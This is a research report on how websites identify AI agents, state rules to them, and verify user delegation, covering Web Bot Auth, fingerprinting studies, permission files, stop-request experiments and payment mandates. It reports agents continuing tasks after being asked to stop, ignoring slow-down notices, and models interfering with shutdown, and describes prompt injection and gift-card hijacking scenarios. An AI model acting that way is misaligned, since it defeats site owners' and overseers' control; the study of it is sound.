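Now that the group has adopted the draft, its members control the text and intend it to become a standard, which may still take a long time. Like all IETF drafts, it expires after six months unless a new version replaces it, in this case on 5 March 2027. DMARC's history suggests that companies may not wait for formal approval, but those that start early risk using an outdated format. The format of the Signature-Agent line has changed since the first deployments, and some operators still send the old version.

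### Who signs

Cloudflare's 2025 *AI crawlers infographic* marked OpenAI's use of Web Bot Auth as "In Progress" and put "No" for Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI's Grok. At least three of those five companies now sign some of their requests, and so does Amazon.

| Operator | What it signs | Share of requests signed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from ChatGPT agent, which browses from OpenAI's servers | Not published |
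| Google | Some requests from Google-Agent, which browses for users | "A subset", with no figure |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents | Not published |
| Meta | Some requests from its Muse assistant and Meta-WebIndexer crawler | "Relatively small", with no figure |

Rijo's list of signers from September does not include Anthropic or xAI. According to the list, Amazon signs with a key for the whole service, so a site can tell that a request came through Amazon but not which customer runs the agent. Amazon plans to introduce separate keys for customers.

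*Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed Meta's signatures in web traffic and wrote on 30 October that they had started around 12 October and were increasing. Meta had not announced the change, and its crawler documentation still described only checks based on addresses. Segura inferred that it was a test. DataDome sells bot detection, so it benefits if signatures cover little traffic, but Segura's claim that sites still need other methods follows from the fact that only some requests are signed.

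Meta's decision matters because Meta sent 17% of the requests from verified bots in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which uses data from Cloudflare Radar. Cloudflare counts a bot as verified when it has confirmed the operator by some method, not necessarily a signature. If Meta signed all its requests, signatures would cover about a sixth of that traffic.

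Cloudflare is well placed to publish the overall share of signed requests, because it checks signatures across its network. In July 2026, Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* had charts of AI traffic by bot and by purpose, but none of signed requests. One chart tracks the use of agent standards on 200,000 popular domains. Cloudflare's related test for individual sites looks for a key directory, according to Search Engine Journal, but a count of directories would not show the share of signed requests, because most shops don't run agents and have no reason to publish signing keys, even if they check every signature they receive.

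Outsiders would also struggle to measure what share of its requests an individual operator signs. They can count the signed requests, but often only the operator knows how many it sent in total, including those that looked like ordinary browser traffic.

### Who checks, and what a signature earns

Most site owners won't have to write software to check signatures. Cloudflare checks them for sites on its network, and Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel can too. Certificates spread to small sites in a similar way, through hosting companies.

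Estimates of how many sites use Cloudflare give a rough idea of how many could benefit. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 22.7% of all websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, found a recognisable anti-bot service on 18.5% of the landing pages it examined. Cloudflare's accounted for 75.9% of the services found, which implies it was on about 14% of those pages. Neither figure shows how many site owners treat signed agents differently, which nobody appears to have measured.

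A valid signature does not by itself earn an agent special treatment at Cloudflare, because the operator first has to register its key directory. In August 2025 Cloudflare introduced a category of "signed agents" for programs that users direct, and its post *The age of agents* promised Enterprise customers a way to set rules for the whole category. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* complains that operators have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and send enough traffic, and that Cloudflare removes inactive operators. A new operator with a valid signature may therefore gain little. There is a reasonable case for the review, since spammers can also sign correctly.

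Cloudflare has also proposed a format for public lists of key directories, with ChatGPT's directory among its examples. A site could follow a list that someone else maintains, which could make it less dependent on Cloudflare's judgement, but somebody would still have to decide which operators belong on the list.

An unsigned request goes through the site's usual bot checks. Google signs only some of its agents' requests, so a site that required signatures would turn away real Google agents. Google therefore tells sites to keep using IP address lists and reverse DNS as their main way of recognising its agents and to treat signatures as an extra.

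### Agents inside the user's own browser

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) names four agents that don't sign at all: OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet browser, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. OpenAI therefore signs for one of its agents but not for Atlas.

All four can run on the user's own computer, which makes signing harder. If the company put its private key in every copy of the software, somebody would extract it and sign whatever they liked. A separate key for each user would let sites track people, which Meunier and Major warn against. The company could keep the key on its own servers and sign there, but that would delay every request, and a single page can require dozens. An open-source agent might not have a company behind it to hold the key.

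A site can still try to recognise these agents by fingerprinting, which means collecting technical and behavioural details that differ between visitors. Wang and colleagues built a test site and had seven agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum. Each agent made 1,000 visits. The researchers recorded details of each visitor's browser, such as fonts and screen size, and how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse.

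The results are F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 when there are none. Browser details alone scored 0.82, because several agents looked identical when they ran on the same Mac. Behaviour alone scored 0.9994, and using both produced no errors. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each button, while people's moved across the page. ChatGPT agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text instead of typing it. Claude's browser extension could type when asked, but with less than a millisecond between keys.

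These scores fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 for behaviour alone, and between 0.93 and 0.97 for the combination, when the researchers trained the software on two tasks and tested it on the third. In some of the errors, the software may have mistaken one agent for another, which matters less to a site that only needs to tell agents from humans. But the combined score may also be too high. Wang and colleagues found that the browser details of most local agents reflected the computers used for the test, and real customers' computers would differ.

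Even a perfect result in a test this small leaves room for many false alarms. The test data included about 109 human visits. With no errors in 109 independent visits, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.7% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 visits, 100 of them by agents, would wrongly flag about 270 human visits. The uncertainty is greater still because each student made several visits and all the students were undergraduates at one university.

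Kang, Jeong and colleagues (*Whose Agent Are You?*, 2026) added details of the network connection and correctly identified every agent, person and conventional crawler in their test. They ran six agents 30 times each. Three of the agents, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, used a browser that identified itself as "HeadlessChrome" and left out the language preference that browsers normally send. Agents that run inside a customer's everyday browser may not have these traits. The method also needs more than a few requests to work well, since its F1 score was only a little above 0.6 after three.

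Fayolle and colleagues tried to identify agents from a single visit without studying their behaviour. Between January and May 2026 they sent six agents to test sites protected by robots.txt, CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles or Cloudflare's free tools. Some agents got past every defence, but technical details still distinguished all six from people and from each other. Attempts at disguise often made agents easier to spot. In Wang and colleagues' data, Skyvern reported the same New York time zone and screen size on a Mac and on a Linux computer, which may be an example of this.

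Developers can remove many of these clues. A program can move the pointer in a curve or pause between keys, and Claude changed how it typed after a single instruction. Fingerprinting also identifies only the software. Anyone can download Browser Use, so a site that recognises it still doesn't know who is running it or whom to complain to.

Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots and sent all seven agents in their study back to the site. Only Manus, Meta's cloud-based agent, was fully blocked, and the other six finished their tasks. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the researchers think it was probably blocked because it identified itself.

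Google's reCAPTCHA team expected identification to help agents. Its presentation to the IETF, *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), argued that anti-abuse systems treat all automation as suspect and that agents would need special treatment to succeed. Operators have a reason to sign only if sites treat identified agents better than unidentified ones. But on Wang and colleagues' test site, the agent that gave its name fared worst.

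## How can a website tell agents what they may do, and do agents comply?

A site can learn from a signed request who runs an agent, but the agent's software still needs a way to learn what the site allows. A robots.txt file covers only which pages a crawler may fetch, so a shop can't use it to let agents search the catalogue while requiring a person's approval for orders. Researchers, companies and standards groups have proposed several ways to state such rules. Few sites seem to use them yet, so the best evidence on whether agents would obey comes from experiments that present requests directly to agents.

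### What the proposals cover

| Proposal | Where it goes | What it covers | What a shop might state |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent-permissions.json | Its own file | Actions on the site's pages | Agents may post three reviews a day |
| agents.txt | Its own file | Services the site offers to agents | Agents can search the catalogue at this address |
| Content Signals | A line in robots.txt | Later use of the content | AI companies should not train on these pages |
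| AI Preferences | robots.txt, or a header sent with each page | Later use of the content | The same, in the IETF's terms |
| terms.txt | Its own file, backed by checks on the server | Purposes and prices | Search is free, and training costs half a cent a page |

The shop's agent-permissions.json file, shown earlier, had resource rules for buttons and forms and an action guideline in English. The format that Marro and colleagues propose can also limit how often agents do something and refer them to an API, an interface built for software. A shop that accepts reviews might add this:

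```json
"resource_rules": [
  { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#review", "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "rate_limit":
      { "max_requests": 3, "window_seconds": 86400 } } }
],
"action_guidelines": [
  { "directive": "MUST",
    "description": "Label each review as the work of an AI agent." }
],
"api": [
  { "type": "openapi",
    "endpoint": "https://shop.example.com/openapi.yaml",
    "description": "Catalogue search and stock levels" }
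]
```

The program that drives the agent's browser can enforce the three-review limit, but only the language model can follow the rule about labels. The last entry lets an agent check stock through the API instead of clicking through pages meant for people. Marro and colleagues have released a Python library that reads these files and a tool that drafts one from plain-English instructions. The format is still their group's own proposal.

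*AGENTS.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026) proposes a file that lists what agents can do on a site. An entry for a service, such as product search, gives its address, the login method and a suggested limit, such as 60 requests a minute. A site can set different limits for different agents, but it identifies them by the name in their requests, which anyone can copy. Cardillo describes the file as advisory and requires servers to enforce the limits themselves. The proposal is an individual IETF draft, which anyone can submit, and it will expire on 14 December 2026 unless Cardillo renews it.

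At least two other designs share the name agents.txt. One is an expired IETF draft for a strict policy file, and the other is a proposal in *Towards an Agent-First Web* for access rules that depend on an agent's purpose. Similarly, *ai-txt* (Cardillo, 2026) uses the name ai.txt for a file about training and other uses of content, while an earlier academic proposal used it for a different format.

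### Rules about training and other uses

Content Signals and AI Preferences deal with what happens to a page after someone fetches it. With Content Signals, a site adds a line to robots.txt:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=yes, ai-train=no
```

A Content Signals line in robots.txt can allow search engines to index a site's pages and AI systems to consult them when answering a question, while asking companies not to train models on them. According to specification.website's *Content Signals in robots.txt*, most crawlers ignore the line. An individual IETF draft from October 2025 expired in April 2026.

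The IETF's AI Preferences working group has spent nearly two years on a similar vocabulary. The current draft, by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, defines three uses that a site can allow, disallow or leave unstated:

- **AI training:** changing the learned parameters of a generative model.
- **AI use:** giving content to a generative model as input, unless the user provides it directly.
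- **Search:** selecting content and sending users to its location.

If statements about the same use conflict, the most restrictive normally applies. *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) specifies how a site can put its preferences in robots.txt or in a header sent with each page. The IETF labels differ from those in Content Signals ("train-ai" instead of "ai-train"), so a site that mixes up the two formats may express no preference. Neither draft has reached the group that approves IETF standards, and Keller and Thomson warn that their text does not yet reflect consensus. Their text also does nothing to ensure that anyone follows a preference.

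The definition of AI use matters most for agents, and the working group has not settled it. The group has not decided whether a user who gives an agent a link has provided the content "directly". If so, a site's decision to disallow AI use would not apply to an agent that opens a page its user named.

The proposal with the most support covers only training. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would honour a shared opt-out written by Anthropic's Kevin Kelley. A site adds a robots.txt group for a made-up crawler name:

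```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

No crawler needs to use this name, and specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* notes that the group doesn't stop anyone from fetching pages. Its advantage is that many existing crawlers can already read it, whereas Google's software discards robots.txt lines it doesn't recognise. A site has to add the group explicitly, because a rule addressed to all crawlers doesn't count. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) reported on 1 November that none of the three companies honoured the opt-out yet. OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*.

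Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, points out that this too is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF, but could become the usual method anyway if four such large companies support it. Cooper criticises the lack of an equivalent for search, since Google and Microsoft run almost the whole web search market and could have supported one. The companies will interpret the opt-out differently. Google will also apply it to grounding, in which Gemini consults web pages to support an answer, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*.

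### A file with a price list

A terms.txt file sets rules for each part of a site and each purpose. The shop might write this for its buying guides:

```
Path: /guides/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: search    allow
Purpose: agent     allow use=reference
Purpose: train-ai  charge 0.005 USD/request
```

Agents may refer to the guides but not reproduce them in full, and companies have to pay to use them for training. Chowdhury, who proposed the format in September 2026, pairs the file with checks on the server. The agent's operator uses Web Bot Auth to sign each request, including the request's purpose. The server compares that purpose with the file, then delivers the page with a signed receipt, replies with the price, or refuses.

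An operator can still lie about its purpose. Chowdhury proposes keeping the signed statement as evidence and withdrawing access if the operator's conduct contradicts it, for example if it claims to run a search engine but never sends visitors. An operator can also avoid the price by not signing, because the file has to let ordinary customers read the guides unsigned. Chowdhury accepts that the system can't force anyone to sign, and instead reserves paid content and subscribers' access for those who do.

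In a prototype of about 600 lines of code, the checks added only 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds to a signed request. Chowdhury measured this on one machine and has not yet studied it with real traffic.

### The argument for a cheap file

Marro and colleagues argue that most sites face confusion more often than malice, and so block useful agents along with harmful ones. A permission file is easy to write, needs no login system, and takes an agent's software little extra work to read. Compliant agents could then follow the site's rules, and the site could focus on detecting and blocking the rest. Developers would also benefit, because their agents would face fewer blocks and CAPTCHAs.

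They expect the file to suit shops, government portals, booking systems and research archives, which benefit when agents complete tasks. Sites that rely on advertising have less reason to publish one, since even an agent that follows the rules may not look at the ads.

The argument is strongest where a site can see a violation. A shop that recognises an agent can count its reviews and block it after the fourth. But a site can't easily enforce its rules for agents against one it mistakes for a person. The benefit to developers also depends on many sites publishing the file and giving better treatment to agents that obey it. Until then a developer gains little by checking for the file, so sites and developers may wait for each other, as browser makers and server operators did with DANE.

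Marro and colleagues accept that nothing stops an agent from ignoring the file, and that people who run their own agents may switch the checks off. They also warn that a malicious site could use the English guidelines for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text to take control of an agent. They recommend treating the file as untrusted input. An agent therefore has to follow a site's reasonable rules and reject its manipulative ones, and the language model again has to tell them apart.

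### Who publishes the files, and who reads them

The largest survey of these files, *From robots.txt to ai.txt* by Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues, covered about 4 million domains. It found that robots.txt is still the main way to state crawler permissions. Files written for AI, such as ai.txt, are beginning to appear, especially on technology-focused domains. Site owners mostly use their rules to block AI agents, and few set finer controls.

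The survey also counted llms.txt files, which give language models a short description of a site and links to the pages worth reading. They grant no permission and set no limits. Hoffmann and colleagues found that some of these files link to content that the same site's access rules block, so an agent that follows those links would break the rules.

Conflicting signals can weaken a site's position. Cloudflare's *Say it once* explains that some crawlers treat a mismatch between a site's stated preferences and what it enforces as a reason to disregard the preferences. Cloudflare now offers a tool that keeps the two consistent. Hoffmann and colleagues found few conflicts between robots.txt and ai.txt, but IPTC, a standards body for news media, reports in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that there is patchy overlap between the ways of opting out of AI.

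Nobody appears to have published an adoption rate for agent-permissions.json or agents.txt, or a test of whether agents request either file. The evidence from robots.txt is discouraging: neither OpenAI's fetcher nor xAI's appeared to read it in tests by Chen and colleagues. A fetcher that skips robots.txt also misses any Content Signals or training opt-out inside it. The IETF's header would avoid this problem by arriving with the page, but the agent's software would still have to look for it.

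### What agents do when a server asks them to leave

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) showed agents a request directly, so they did not have to fetch it. The agents logged in to a server over SSH, the standard protocol for controlling a remote computer, with valid credentials and a harmless task, such as checking free disk space. The login notice, which Munirathinam calls a Recuse Signal, contained a line for software to recognise and a sentence asking AI agents to disconnect and report the notice to their operator.

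In the first experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each withdrew in all five runs with the notice and completed the task in all five runs without it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, withdrew in both of its runs with the notice. When Munirathinam added an instruction saying that the server's owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs, while the other two agents still withdrew every time. Claude Code gave the server's notice more weight than a claim of permission in its instructions.

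Either response could be right, because an authorised operator would want the agent to continue, but an agent that trusts any claim of authority is easy to deceive. A malicious server could also use such a notice to turn agents away. A file at a fixed address on the site is harder to fake.

A larger experiment ran five models 20 times each with the request to leave. Two other experiments gave some of these models a longer task (a health check of the server) and asked them to stop partway through. The table combines the results.

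| Model | Withdrew when asked at login | Stopped when asked mid-task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 3 that registered the notice | Not tested |

Among the four models that reliably received the notice, compliance ranged from 55% to 100%. Llama usually failed to connect or produced garbled output, so its result is weak evidence of whether it would comply. The rates are imprecise because each model had only 20 runs, and Gemini's true rate could plausibly be between about 32% and 77%. Munirathinam designed the signal and tested it on a single server.

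The agents ignored milder requests. When the notice asked them to slow down, they sent about as many commands as they did without it, though the disk check needed so few commands that there was little to slow down. Another version allowed them to continue but expected them to acknowledge the notice, and none did so in 100 runs. These results suggest that agents may also ignore other rules that depend on a model's restraint, such as a limit of three reviews a day.

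Where the stop request appeared affected whether the OpenAI models noticed it, but not whether they obeyed it. In the first of the mid-task experiments, none of the 20 runs that received the request in a command's output mentioned it, while all 20 that received it in the conversation did. Both groups still ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was most of the remaining work. Munirathinam notes that a model that finishes two harmless commands and then reports the request may be wrapping up rather than defying the server.

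Gemini obeyed the stop request far more often than either OpenAI model, although it was the least likely of the four to withdraw at login. So a model's response to one kind of request doesn't reliably predict its response to another.

The last experiment tested software that monitors the agent's tools and ends the run as soon as a stop request appears. It stopped all 120 runs with a request, across six models, and none of the 60 runs without one. The software leaves the model no choice, so this result confirms only that the software works. When the models could decide, Gemini stopped in all 20 runs and the other five models stopped in 8 of 100. Together, these results support Marro and colleagues' plan to check clicks in the browser software instead of relying on the model to remember the rules.

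These models are old. OpenAI has since moved from GPT-4o to GPT-6, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, took part only in the last experiment, which used a simulated task. Nobody appears to have repeated the tests on current models, which may follow instructions better but may also be more persistent in finishing a task. Munirathinam cites Schlatter and colleagues (2025), who ran more than 100,000 trials in which a model learned that its environment would shut down before it could finish. Several models interfered with the shutdown, in up to 97% of cases even when instructed to allow it.

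### What developers have promised

Few developers have committed to following even robots.txt, the oldest of these signals. According to Munirathinam, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) examined 30 deployed agents and found only six whose developers say their crawlers respect it. The other 24 may still obey it, but a site owner who catches one ignoring it can't cite a stated commitment.

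Promises also differ by company and by program. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by the blog No Hacks, commits the company's bots to following robots.txt. OpenAI lets sites control its training and search crawlers separately, but sites can't always control ChatGPT-User. The four companies' October commitment covers training, so it doesn't limit an agent shopping for a customer.

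## How can an agent prove what its user allowed?

A site can use a file to tell agents that a purchase needs the customer's approval, but the shop also needs evidence that the customer gave it. Delegation means giving an agent limited authority to act for someone, such as permission to buy one pair of running shoes for up to £90 before Friday. A delegation credential is a signed or token-based record of that permission, which the agent presents to the shop or the payment company.

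The recipient has to check that the credential covers this kind of action, that the amount is within the limit, that it has not expired and that the user has not cancelled it. The recipient also needs evidence that the agent presenting it is the one the user chose, because a thief may have copied the credential.

### Passwords, keys and OAuth tokens

The easiest way to give an agent access to an account is to share the password or let the agent work in a browser that is already logged in. The agent can then do almost anything the customer can, and the service has no record of any limits. Loosemore advises services to treat a logged-in session as evidence that somebody controls the account, but not as evidence that a person is clicking.

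An API key is a long string that gives software access to an account. It shows that the requester holds the key but usually shows nothing about the task. Many keys work until somebody replaces them.

With OAuth, a widely used authorization standard, the user logs in to the service directly and approves the access that the agent's software requests. The service then issues a temporary access token. The agent never handles the password, and the user can withdraw the agent's access without changing the password. But a token usually covers a broad type of access, such as reading a calendar or placing orders, rather than a specific action like buying one pair of shoes for under £90.

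OAuth is also the standard login method for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect agents to tools such as databases and calendars. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the agent's software requests access tokens on the user's behalf, an authorization server interacts with the user and issues them, and the MCP server, which offers the tools, accepts them. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, stresses that an MCP server must check that each token is meant for it. Otherwise, a malicious server could use a token it received from a user to access another server.

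Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) makes authorization optional and says only that web-based servers that support it "should" follow the OAuth rules, although some research papers describe OAuth as mandatory for remote MCP servers. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many tools rely on outside services that don't accept OAuth, so users have to give the tool a long-lived API key.

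### One purchase with a £90 cap

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can express a limit like the one on the shoes in signed records called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate for the order and a Payment Mandate for the money. If the customer is present, they approve the exact purchase. Otherwise they approve limits in advance in "open" mandates, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular order. According to Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google added this second option in April 2026, with the example of buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

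The open Payment Mandate for the shoes might contain this (the long values are shortened):

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "GBP", "max": 9000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ { "id": "shop_1", "name": "Example Shop",
                     "website": "https://shop.example.com" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
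      "conditional_transaction_id": "FzLoxbb..." }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256",
                    "x": "QpSyxPQ...", "y": "37HLd7J..." } },
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796947200
}
```

The agent can spend at most 9,000 pence, and only at Example Shop. The "reference" ties the payment to the open Checkout Mandate, and the "cnf" entry holds the agent's public key. The mandate is valid from 9:00 UTC on 5 December 2026 until 00:00 on Friday 11 December.

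AP2's *Flow Examples* describes who signs and checks what when the customer is absent:

1. The agent drafts both open mandates, and a trusted screen, which must not run on a language model, shows them to the customer. The customer confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the screen signs with the customer's key.
2. The agent finds a pair for £84. The shop signs the order, so nobody can change the price unnoticed.
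3. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate with its own key. Both contain a digest of the shop's signed order.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the customer's payment details. This company checks the signatures, the expiry time, the shop and the amount, then returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the digest matches its order and that the order meets the customer's conditions.
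6. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and collects the money.
7. The processor and the shop send back signed receipts.

If the shoes cost £120, the credential provider refuses at step 4. If the shop can't tell whether the order meets a condition, it can return an error that brings the customer back to approve the exact order. A thief who copies the open mandate can't use it without the agent's private key.

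AP2's documentation is still inconsistent about how to write spending limits. Its *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, and its main sample correctly writes a $200 limit as 20000, but another example gives a maximum of 100.50. A checker that read 100.50 as cents would refuse any payment over about a dollar.

### What the signatures leave open

AP2 lets the customer sign an open mandate, but it also lets the company that provides the agent sign for them. The sample mandate uses a key labelled "agent-provider-key-1". When the company signs, the shop relies on it to have asked the customer properly, much as people receiving a call rely on a phone company that signs it with an A.

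The agent also drafts the limits that the customer approves. If the agent misunderstands the request or a malicious web page misleads it, the customer has to notice the mistake on the screen. Even if the limits are correct, a seller's page could manipulate the agent into picking an £84 pair in the wrong style, and every signature would still be valid.

Another weakness is that only the shop checks the items before the sale, and it earns money if the sale goes ahead. *AP2 Mandates*, part of the UCP shopping protocol, which works with AP2, explains that the Checkout Mandate protects the business and the Payment Mandate protects the funds. The closed Payment Mandate lists the shop and the amount but not the items, so it can't be used to check them. A customer who received the wrong shoes could use the mandates and receipts as evidence, but AP2 doesn't set rules for resolving disputes or for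 how long anyone must keep the records.

The £90 limit applies to each payment, so an agent that used the mandate three times could spend £270. AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate unless the shop or payment company has rejected the previous attempt. But AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the credential provider should keep track of the mandates it has accepted. AP2 requires such tracking when a customer allows repeat purchases within a total budget. If the customer allowed cards from two providers, each would also need to know what the other had approved.

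### The card networks' schemes

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, a framework compatible with AP2 that lets users authorise and control what agents do for them. Mastercard also wants agents to pay with a tokenized version of the customer's chosen card, which would preserve the customer's rewards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). A tokenized card replaces the real card number with a substitute, which limits the damage from a leak but does not by itself show what the customer agreed to buy.

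Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online summary and a weaker source than a specification, the protocol lets a shop check that an agent is genuine but not what the customer authorised. If that is right, it works more like Web Bot Auth than like a mandate.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes login standards, may bring these schemes together. In April, FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop payment specifications from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group developing them. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the specifications as still in development.

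### Passing a permission along a chain of agents

An assistant may hand part of a job to a second agent, which may use a third. The current version of AP2 does not cover this case. An OAuth extension lets software exchange one token for another when it passes a task on, but each exchange requires contact with the authorization server.

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a single token, called a Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) token, that keeps the whole history of a delegation. It contains the user's identifier, a plain-language statement of what they want and, optionally, a list of permitted tools and a maximum number of handovers. Each time an agent passes on the task, it adds an entry. The signature on that entry covers everything before it, so changing the second entry invalidates its signature and all the later ones. The receiver also checks that the token has not expired and that it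 belongs to the current session.

A receiver needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the time, so it can check an HDP token offline. But it can't learn offline that the user has cancelled the permission, so HDP relies on tokens expiring quickly, after 24 hours by default. A rival design, the Intent Provenance Protocol, has agents check a central list of cancelled permissions before every action. Cancellations take effect sooner, but agents can't work if the list is unavailable.

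In HDP's first version, the issuer's key signs every entry, so an entry doesn't prove which agent made it. Dalugoda plans separate keys for the next version. HDP also records the user's wishes but doesn't enforce them. A hijacked agent could add an entry with a misleading summary of what it did, and the signatures would still be valid.

Not everyone thinks agents need new formats. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies OAuth and other existing standards to agents. It is an IETF draft written by employees of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Okta and other companies. Loosemore also expects existing login systems to remain the foundation, but sees a new problem in turning a person's instruction into limits that another organisation can check.

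| Route | What it proves | How the user can limit or end it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password or session | Somebody controls the account | Log out or change the password | Whether an agent is acting, and what the user allowed |
| Static API key | The requester holds the key | Replace the key | Who is using it, and for what task |
| OAuth token | Somebody with access to the account approved certain kinds of access | Type of access, expiry, withdrawal | Whether the user wanted this particular action |
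| AP2 mandate | The customer, or the agent's provider, signed limits that this purchase meets | Price, shop, date | Whether the customer understood the limits, and whether the item is right |
| HDP token | The issuer recorded an approval and a chain of handovers | Tools, number of handovers, expiry | Whether the actions match the record |

### What agent tool servers use

Three studies have counted how MCP servers control access, but they counted different things.

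| Study | What it counted | OAuth | Static keys or tokens | No authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer, October 2025 | Open-source server programs on GitHub | 8.5% | 53% | About 12% needed no credentials |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 30.45% | 29.00% | 40.55% |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 414 live servers | 8.2% | Not separated | Not separated |

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate for servers on the public internet. The researchers found candidates through two security search engines and confirmed that each responded as an MCP server. Most of the servers without authentication that they sampled at random were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

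The 2025 figures come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), written for Astrix, which sells credential security. An AI model classified the servers by reading the descriptions in 5,205 repositories, about 30% of which turned out not to contain real servers. The model couldn't determine what kind of credential 26.4% of servers used. Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where the specification advises against the OAuth procedure, so a low OAuth share is partly what its designers intended. The rise from 8.5% to 30.45% therefore doesn't measure growth.

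*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found no OAuth on 91.8% of the servers tested. Some of these may have required a key instead, so the share open to anyone could be lower. The sample probably leans toward open servers, because a scanner can test more of a server that lets it in. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

A server can use OAuth without it working properly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. They could test only a small part of the 2,428 OAuth servers, mostly because of connection failures, company restrictions and registration methods they couldn't automate, so the untested servers may be better or worse.

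Whether a server requires a login seems to depend heavily on its host. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found that 53 of 56 reachable servers hosted by the company Smithery required a login, compared with 10 of 20 elsewhere. Smithery puts an OAuth login in front of the servers it hosts, so developers don't have to build one. Other popular hosts give a server a public address without requiring a login, according to Padilla. Sohail warns that the difference may arise because careful developers prefer Smithery, and the sample is small and dates from June 2025. Still, hosting companies helped spread HTTPS in much the same way, by providing certificates automatically.

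### How many purchases agents make

Payment companies have published little about how often agents make payments. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its last financial year but didn't disclose how many came from agents, according to *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026). Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expected agent transactions to remain "very small" compared with the rest of the business over the next year, even though Visa has nearly 50 live AI partners and plans to double that number. In September he had said that people were using AI to shop but not yet letting agents control payments (*Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, PYMNTS, 2026).

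In July, Mastercard cited research showing that agents were involved in 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, which implies that the average purchase involving an agent was about half the usual size. These figures don't show how many purchases carried a signed mandate, and nobody appears to have published that number for AP2 or either card network.

### Why identity isn't enough, and what limits can do

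In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) agrees with Flanagan that knowing who is making a request doesn't settle whether to allow it. Suppose hidden instructions on a web page lead a well-known company's agent to try to buy gift cards for a criminal. The company's signature is valid and the customer is logged in, so a shop that checks only identity would accept the order.

A mandate that permits only running shoes would stop the gift card purchase. But no credential can show a person's intent directly. The shop can only compare the order with the limits somebody wrote down, and many agents will arrive without written limits.

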